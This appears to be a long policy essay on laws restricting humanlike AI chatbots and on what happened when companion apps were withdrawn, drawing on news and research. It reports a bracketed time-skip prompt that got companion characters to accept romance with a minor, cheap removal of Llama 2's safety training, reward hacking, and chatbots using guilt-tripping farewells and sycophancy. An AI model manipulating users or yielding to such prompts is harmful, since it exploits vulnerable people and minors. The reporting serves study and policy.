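The Future of Privacy Forum offered the sentence "I'm proud of you for telling me that" as a hard case for New York, and it shows how far the laws differ. For example, a fourteen-year-old girl tells a homework tutor built on a large language model that she has been lost since her class started fractions and was too embarrassed to tell her teacher. The tutor replies with that sentence and starts again from halves and quarters.

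The tutor's reply is probably unlawful in New York. The clause on emotions seems to be a bigger problem than the Forum's question of whether the reply was encouragement or forbidden flattery, because the tutor claims to feel pride, a human emotion. Being proud of someone also implies a relationship, and perhaps a teacher's authority. The clause on raising a user's feelings is less of a concern, since the girl mentioned her embarrassment first. Under the January draft, the reply's first word would have been a violation.

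The company might claim the exemption for technical assistance, if a court agrees that teaching fractions qualifies. But the exemption requires that the tutor be unable to respond on other topics, and a reply about a child's courage is some evidence that this one can. A safer reply, still good but a little colder, would be "Many people find fractions hard. Here is another way to look at them."

China's final measures would allow the original reply because they exempt educational services that do not provide ongoing emotional interaction, and a single kind sentence is not ongoing interaction. If the tutor greeted the girl as a friend every evening and asked about her day, the company could lose the exemption. The tutor could still express pride, as long as it did not pose as her sister or make her dependent on it.

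The December draft was riskier for the company. Under Hong's test, a tutor that detected the girl's embarrassment and chose its words accordingly would meet two criteria and count as engaging in emotional interaction. A tutor that showed her the same words without detecting any emotion, because it printed them whenever a pupil admitted to being stuck, would meet one at most.

California's SB 243 would apply only if the tutor counted as a companion chatbot. A tutor that forgets each session and discusses only mathematics probably cannot meet anyone's social needs or sustain a relationship, as the law's definition requires. A general assistant used for the same tutoring might. If it did, the law would require only that the company tell the girl she was using AI and remind her to take breaks.

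SB 1119 applies more directly to the reply itself. Its June 2026 version required measures to stop a chatbot from claiming to be sentient, and a claim to feel pride arguably implies sentience. It also required measures against "excessively sycophantic" replies. The committee's analysis defines sycophancy as validating a user's preferences or desires with the main purpose or effect of increasing engagement, and treats it as excessive if it is likely to substantially impair the user's choices. One sentence that helps a girl admit she is stuck is far from meeting that definition. Brinsa notes that the final law generally requires "reasonable measures", so a company that had tested its tutor properly would have a defence that New York does not offer.

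California's definition of flattery is better targeted than New York's but harder to apply. New York's attorney general can identify flattery from a screenshot, while applying California's definition requires finding out why a chatbot praises children and how the praise affects them.

### Limits on ability

None of these laws restricts how capable a system may be. The tutor could be better at mathematics than anyone in the world, as long as it didn't claim to have feelings. The EU's AI Act allows developers to build the most powerful general models but imposes extra duties on those who do. It presumes that any general model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations belongs in this category.

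On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, and a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. They suggested perplexity as the measure, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The Next Web reported the proposal in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

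Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The tester gives the model a passage it has not seen, one word at a time, and records the probability it gave to each word that actually came next. (Real models work with pieces of words.) If those probabilities are p<sub>1</sub> to p<sub>N</sub>, then

perplexity = (p<sub>1</sub> × p<sub>2</sub> × … × p<sub>N</sub>)<sup>−1/N</sup>

If a model gives the right word a probability of 1/2 the first time and 1/8 the second, the product is 1/16 and the perplexity is 4. This is the same perplexity as choosing among four equally likely words each time. Lower is better, and a model that always gave the right word a probability of 1 would score 1.

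The measure is attractive for a rule because it gives a single number, a developer can calculate it during training, and predicting text well draws on many kinds of knowledge. For example, understanding a proof helps in predicting its next line.

Skill at predicting text is a strange measure of how far AI exceeds people. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that people were worse at predicting the next piece of text than even quite small language models, which could do very little useful work. By this measure, AI passed human ability years ago. A limit based on it would therefore have to be a score chosen for some reason other than human ability, such as what models with that score have proved able to do.

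Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also argued that a limit based on it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success.

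The last and perhaps most serious objection is that reinforcement learning can make a model much better at writing software or running a long project without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A company close to the limit could shift its effort from improving predictions to this kind of training. The model's score would stay within the legal limit while the model became more capable and probably harder to control, since a model trained with rewards can learn unintended ways to earn them.

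Limits on computing power may also fail to cover advanced models. Kaplan wrote that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Aguirre's proposed limit on training is ten times higher, so it would have allowed Anthropic to train those models.

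## What happened when humanlike AI was restricted, 2023 to 2026

No government has yet enforced a limit on how capable an AI system may be, so nearly all the evidence on restricting humanlike AI concerns chatbots that people used as friends or partners. Governments ordered few of these restrictions. More often a company withdrew a chatbot or feature because a regulator, a lawsuit or bad publicity had made it risky to keep.

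### Replika in 2023

The San Francisco company Luka makes Replika, a companion app whose users name a character and may talk to it for years. By early 2023, many subscribers were using it for romance and sex. On 2 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Luka to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It objected that the app did not check users' ages even though its replies could be sexual, and that children could not legally agree to Luka's use of their data.

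The order applied only to Italy and set no rules for how Luka's characters should talk. But that same month Luka blocked erotic role-play for users worldwide, and characters that had flirted for years began changing the subject. Some users said the company had lobotomised their partners. Moderators of a Replika forum on Reddit posted links to suicide helplines.

In late March Luka let anyone who had joined before February go back to the older version, so for those users the restriction lasted less than two months. The Italian case continued, and in 2025 the Garante fined Luka 5 million euros.

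Julian De Freitas and colleagues examined the episode in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024). They found that users mourned because they felt the character had become someone else, and that many felt closer to their Replika than to their best human friend. People who post on a Replika forum or answer a survey about the app are probably more attached to it than most users, but the study shows that changing a character's manner can hurt people even if the company deletes nothing.

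### Character.AI and its younger users

Character.AI runs a site where people talk to characters that other users have written. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had talked with one of its characters for months. Other families sued later.

On 29 October 2025 the company announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by 25 November. Until then, it limited them to two hours of chat a day, and later to less. No law required this, but the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, had opened an inquiry into companion chatbots, and the day before the announcement two senators had introduced a bill to keep minors from using them.

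Character.AI offered teenagers a feature called Stories instead, in which they choose what happens next in a piece of fiction. Their reactions to the ban were mixed. TechCrunch quoted a teenager on Reddit who was furious but also glad, because it might finally end an addiction.

It is hard to tell how many minors the ban affected. The company said fewer than 10 percent of its users were under 18, but that figure relied on the ages users had given. It promised to estimate ages from behaviour and to ask for documents in doubtful cases, but minors who failed the check could still use other apps.

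### Two goodbyes to GPT-4o

OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a warm and often flattering manner. In April 2025 the company reversed an update within days because it had made the model too sycophantic. On 7 August it launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without notice. After many users complained, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within a week.

Huiqian Lai analysed 1,482 social media posts from the campaign to keep the model. Some people had built their work around it, and others felt they had lost a friend. Lai also found that the lack of choice turned private complaints into a protest about users' rights.

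OpenAI tried again in 2026, removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February after about two weeks' notice. It said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so that could still mean several hundred thousand people. As a substitute, the company pointed to settings that make its newer models friendlier or more enthusiastic.

No regulator had ordered either withdrawal. OpenAI had a reason to retire GPT-4o, because families were suing the company over suicides that they linked to the model, but companies also routinely retire old models to save money. The new settings suggest that OpenAI did not object to warmth itself.

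### China's chatbots drop their characters

The largest withdrawal came in China in the summer of 2026. Three big chatbot apps had let users talk to custom characters, which Chinese companies call agents. The apps were Doubao, from TikTok's owner ByteDance; Qwen, from the online retailer Alibaba; and Yuanbao, from Tencent, which owns WeChat. A Doubao user could give a character a personality and a voice, call it on the way home and send it a photo of dinner.

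Tencent closed the feature on 30 June. Doubao told its users on 3 July that its agents would go offline on 15 July, and Qwen followed a day later. *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Doubao gave "product function adjustments" as its reason. But China's measures on humanlike AI also took effect on 15 July.

The measures did not require the closures, since they still allow companions for adults. Huang Wenhong, of a Chinese research institute for the information industry, said the rules had added guardrails to custom agents, not put the brakes on them (Science and Technology Daily (科技日报), *AI拟人化互动服务不得踩红线*, 2026). Yet the companies withdrew the whole feature. More than 20 million people had used Doubao's English tutor, Owen, which seems to be the kind of educational service the measures exempt.

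One explanation is that nobody could check so many characters. Doubao already had more than 8 million in 2024, according to TMTPost's (钛媒体) *千万人与豆包AI伴侣共度的最后一周*. Zhang Linghan, who heads an institute of AI law in Beijing, told Southern Metropolis Daily that a tool can turn into a companion if it starts to remember a user's feelings, and that platforms had closed off access to be safe. In an interview with Song and Wen (宋, 温) for *AI拟人化新规正式落地* (2026), Xue Jun, a law professor at Peking University, blamed the cost of compliance and the vagueness of "emotional interaction". He also doubted whether anyone can supervise such private conversations.

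Money probably mattered too. TMTPost estimates that an ordinary question takes three to five exchanges, while a companion may have to draw on dozens or hundreds, which uses far more computing power. Doubao had offered companions for free, but now directed users to Maoxiang, another ByteDance app, which sells subscriptions and extras. Some users concluded that ByteDance had closed the feature to make them pay. TMTPost asked people who had posted this claim where they had heard it, and most said they had copied it from someone else's comment.

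The law therefore determined when the companies closed services and was much of the reason they did, but the companies decided how much to close. They could have kept AI tutors and office assistants, or checked the ages of people who wanted an AI boyfriend.

Smaller companies made different choices. The app EVE stayed open, but only to adults, and required every user to verify their identity. NetEase closed its companion app, Miaoshi, on 14 July, and its customer service called this a normal business adjustment, as Fu and Feng (付, 冯) report in *多平台宣布下线AI对话智能体功能* (2026).

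### How users took it

Li Linlin, 24, had exchanged about 700,000 words with her AI boyfriend over two years, and cried for days after losing him. She told the Associated Press that it was as if their parents had forced them apart. The AP report, published by ABC News as *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026), describes many complaints. Some people deleted the apps in protest, and others urged users to call the companies and the authorities.

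Many users tried to rebuild their companions by uploading old conversations to another app. Doubao's users had until 15 October to move their data to Maoxiang before ByteDance deleted it, but Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026) says Qwen gave its users no grace period. One woman who had exported her Doubao chats told TMTPost that starting again in a new app was like raising a stranger from scratch. Angry users gave Maoxiang one-star reviews, which annoyed the people already using it.

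Rival apps advertised to the displaced users, and some, including Xingye, a companion app from the AI developer MiniMax, offered to move a character with one click. In April 2023, MiniMax had withdrawn an earlier companion app, Glow, from several app stores because of pornographic content. Three years later, it was gaining users from companies that had become more cautious.

The rules still allow adults to have virtual partners, so it would be odd if their purpose were to get women to give up virtual boyfriends and have children, as some Chinese users suspected. Zhang (2026), in *China’s crackdown on AI companions won’t fill the emotional void*, makes the better criticism that the rules do little for people who turned to AI because nobody else would listen. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) gives the government's side, citing a 2025 survey of more than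 8,500 minors in which over 20 percent said they wanted to chat only with AI, not with real people.

Companions were also starting to have physical bodies. On 30 June the robot maker UBTech presented a line of full-size, lifelike humanoids for emotional companionship, priced from 119,800 to 990,000 yuan (roughly $18,000 to $150,000). The company said it was following the new measures and that its robots were for adults and were "not boyfriends, girlfriends or partners".

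### Enforcement after July

In *AI拟人化新规前夜* (2026), published the day before the measures took effect, the reporter He Xin (何) described testing ten of the apps that remained. All ten had a mode for minors, but none of these modes fully blocked intimate role-play, and only two apps had any way of checking a minor's identity. Several characters at first refused to be a child's boyfriend or girlfriend, but they accepted the romance as fact after He Xin typed, in brackets, that some time had passed and the two had grown fond of each other.

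Some things had improved on the first day. Beijing Daily (北京日报) reported in *“AI陪伴”新规落地，多平台未成年人使用权限进一步收紧* (2026) that Maoxiang and another app, Zhumengdao, had added reminders after two hours of use. Zhumengdao limited minors to 40 minutes a day. Maoxiang's mode for minors was too strict and blocked even an English tutor. But new users could still start on either app without proving their age. When a reporter told a character on Maoxiang that he was 13, a warning appeared, and he closed it and carried on.

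The apps also had to make clear that users were talking to AI. Beijing Daily's second report, *“AI陪伴”新规下监管如何真正落地* (2026), found that dozens of characters carried this notice in small, pale grey type that was barely visible against the background. After about ten exchanges with a character on Xingye, the reporter got a message offering a secret file for 400 "diamonds", or 4 yuan.

A month later, Beijing News (新京报) tested eight apps for *AI陪伴新规满月* (2026). On six, a user could dismiss the offer of a minors' mode with one tap. The other two required a name and identity number for adult use but did not check the user's face, so a girl in her last year of middle school had registered with her parents' and sister's identity numbers. She had three adult accounts and one for minors, and chatted for two or three hours a day in term time. Her parents did not know. Some users also told the newspaper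 they thought their characters had become duller since the changes and that they now had to pay for the quality they used to get free.

The regulator's figures are large, but they cover all kinds of AI misuse and provide little information about companions. The regulator began its campaign in April. By early July, before the measures took effect, officials had dealt with more than 14,000 websites, apps and agents, according to *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026) on the regulator's site, 中国网信网. Shanghai alone had already reported removing more than 14,000 agents, so either one city accounted for nearly the whole national total or the offices were counting different things.

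A second announcement, *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026), covers the campaign up to 2 September. It lists 5.61 million deleted items, 49,000 accounts and more than 2,400 websites and apps. The deleted items include faked disaster footage and videos that put celebrities' faces on other people's bodies. The announcement also mentions apps, with their names partly masked, whose characters produced pornographic material, but it gives no separate count for breaches of the July measures.

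Fines alone are unlikely to change much. Duball reports in *China's regulation on AI companions takes force* that the fine for an ordinary violation is at most 100,000 yuan. MiniMax took in $18.75 million from Xingye and its overseas version in the first nine months of 2025, so even the top fine of 200,000 yuan would be less than half a day's revenue from the two apps. Removal from app stores is a more serious threat. One companion app, EchoMe, was removed in May after Southern Metropolis Daily exposed it and local officials intervened, and it was still unavailable in late July.

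### Models that people can download

ByteDance could end millions of relationships in one evening because it ran the characters on its own computers. Other developers publish a model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can run the model without the developer's help, and the developer cannot alter or recall that copy.

Much of an AI companion is text, which makes it fairly easy to move to another model. A program places a description of the character and some of the past conversation before each new message. SillyTavern, a free program, does this with whatever model its user chooses. Someone who has saved her conversations can therefore give another model the same name, history and pet names, but not the same voice, which comes largely from the original model's weights. OpenAI never published GPT-4o's weights, so its admirers could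 copy what it had written to them but couldn't copy the model itself.

Downloadable models have been able to pass as people for some time. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen recruited 284 students and online workers. Each judge exchanged messages with a person and a model at the same time for five minutes, then decided which was the person. Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73 percent of the time. They picked Llama 3.1, which Meta released for download in 2024, 56 percent of the time, about as often as if they had guessed.

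Training a model to behave less like a person does not restrict people who download it either, since they can retrain it. In 2023 Pranav Gade and colleagues removed most of the safety training from a version of Llama 2 for less than $200. They studied dangerous requests, but the same method should work on a model trained to deny having feelings.

Governments can still regulate humanlike AI to some extent. The Llama model that Jones and Bergen tested is far too big for a home computer, though smaller models run on a good laptop. TMTPost points out that SillyTavern users have to build a character from nothing and keep adjusting it, whereas Doubao made this easy. Most people will probably keep using apps, which depend on app stores and payment companies that a government can regulate. But China's measures place duties on companies that provide a service, and no company is providing one when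 someone runs their own copy at home.

### Measuring likeness

In Jones and Bergen's experiment, GPT-4.5 did so well only when it was instructed to play a shy young person who knew internet slang. When that instruction was left out, judges took it for the human 36 percent of the time. A law that limited how humanlike each model could be would therefore have to specify the model's instructions.

In *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025), Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues tested four systems, from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, for 14 humanlike behaviours over whole conversations. These included claiming to have feelings, expressing empathy and using "I". They used one language model to simulate the user and others to label the behaviours in the replies. The four systems behaved similarly, mostly using first-person pronouns and expressing empathy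 and validation. Most of the behaviours appeared only after several exchanges, so an inspector who asked a single question would miss them.

The team then had 1,101 people talk to either a more or a less humanlike version of a chatbot. People who talked to the more humanlike version were more likely to see it as humanlike, which suggests that the 14 behaviours are reasonable to count. The companies have since replaced all four systems, so the scores are out of date, but anyone can repeat the method on newer ones.

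Myra Cheng, Sunny Yu and Dan Jurafsky (2025) reduced likeness to a single number, which they call HumT. They asked how probable a small language model finds a piece of text after words such as "he said" or "she said", compared with "it said":

HumT = log [P(text after "he said" or "she said") / P(text after "it said")]

If the model assigns "I'm so glad you told me" eight times the probability after "she said" as after "it said", the score is log 8, or about 2.1. A line from a railway timetable might be more probable after "it said", which would give it a score below zero.

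Cheng and her colleagues applied the measure to collections of replies that people had already compared, and found that users often preferred the less humanlike one. They also trained a model to produce lower-scoring replies, and it performed about as well as before. These results weaken the argument that a chatbot has to sound like a person to be useful. However, the score measures tone, so a chatbot that claimed to be a human dentist in a dry tone might still get a low score.

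### Whether removing human cues helps

Michelle Cohn and colleagues (2024) showed 2,165 Americans answers from a supposed AI system that called itself "I" or "the system", in text alone or with a voice as well. The voice made people see the system as more human and rate its answers as more accurate. "I" made the answers seem more accurate and less risky on only one of the topics. Forbidding chatbots to use "I" would apparently have had less effect than removing the voice.

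People can see a chatbot as human without becoming attached to it. Researchers at MIT and OpenAI, led by Cathy Mengying Fang, had 981 people use ChatGPT daily for four weeks, with text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice. The people with the expressive voice did not come out worst, as they should have if human cues were the main cause of dependence. People with either voice were at first slightly less lonely and less dependent than those who typed, though the advantage faded among heavy users. Heavy users were lonelier and more dependent in every format, but this may be because lonely people use chatbots more. Everyone in the study used a chatbot, so the study cannot show whether they would have been better off without one.

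How a chatbot behaves seems to matter more than how it sounds. Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues (2025) ran trials with 3,532 people in which they adjusted a model's internal workings to make it more or less relationship-seeking. Relationship-seeking models produced more attachment, and a month of such conversations brought no measurable benefit to people's mental or social health. This is the best evidence that making chatbots less relationship-seeking would reduce attachment while depriving users of little, at least for people who volunteer for a study. Someone like Li Linlin, after two years of conversations, might lose much more.

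Colder models may even be better for factual work. Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Hafner and Luc Rocher (2025) trained five models to be warmer and found that the models' error rates on tasks such as answering medical questions rose by 10 to 30 percentage points. Models they trained to be colder stayed about as accurate as the originals.

Telling people that they are talking to AI has clear effects if they did not already know. Xueming Luo and colleagues (2019) studied sales calls to more than 6,200 customers of a Chinese finance company. When a voice bot did not disclose that it was a bot, it sold as well as skilled staff. Disclosing this at the start of the call ended the deception but reduced sales by almost 80 percent.

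Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that regular reminders that a chatbot is not human could harm users of companion apps, who already know this. Some people confide in a chatbot because it is not human and will not judge them, and reminding a distressed person that her only confidant is not real may make her feel more alone. Their argument is plausible, but it is based mostly on other research, not on a test of the reminders that New York and California now require.

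Forbidding particular tactics may be more effective. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues had 3,300 American adults chat with an AI companion and then say goodbye. The companion replied with either a plain farewell or a message that made them feel guilty for leaving or hinted at something they had not yet heard. The most effective of these messages kept people chatting up to 14 times as much after the goodbye as the plain farewell did. They stayed mostly out of curiosity or anger, and did not enjoy the conversation more than people who got the plain farewell.
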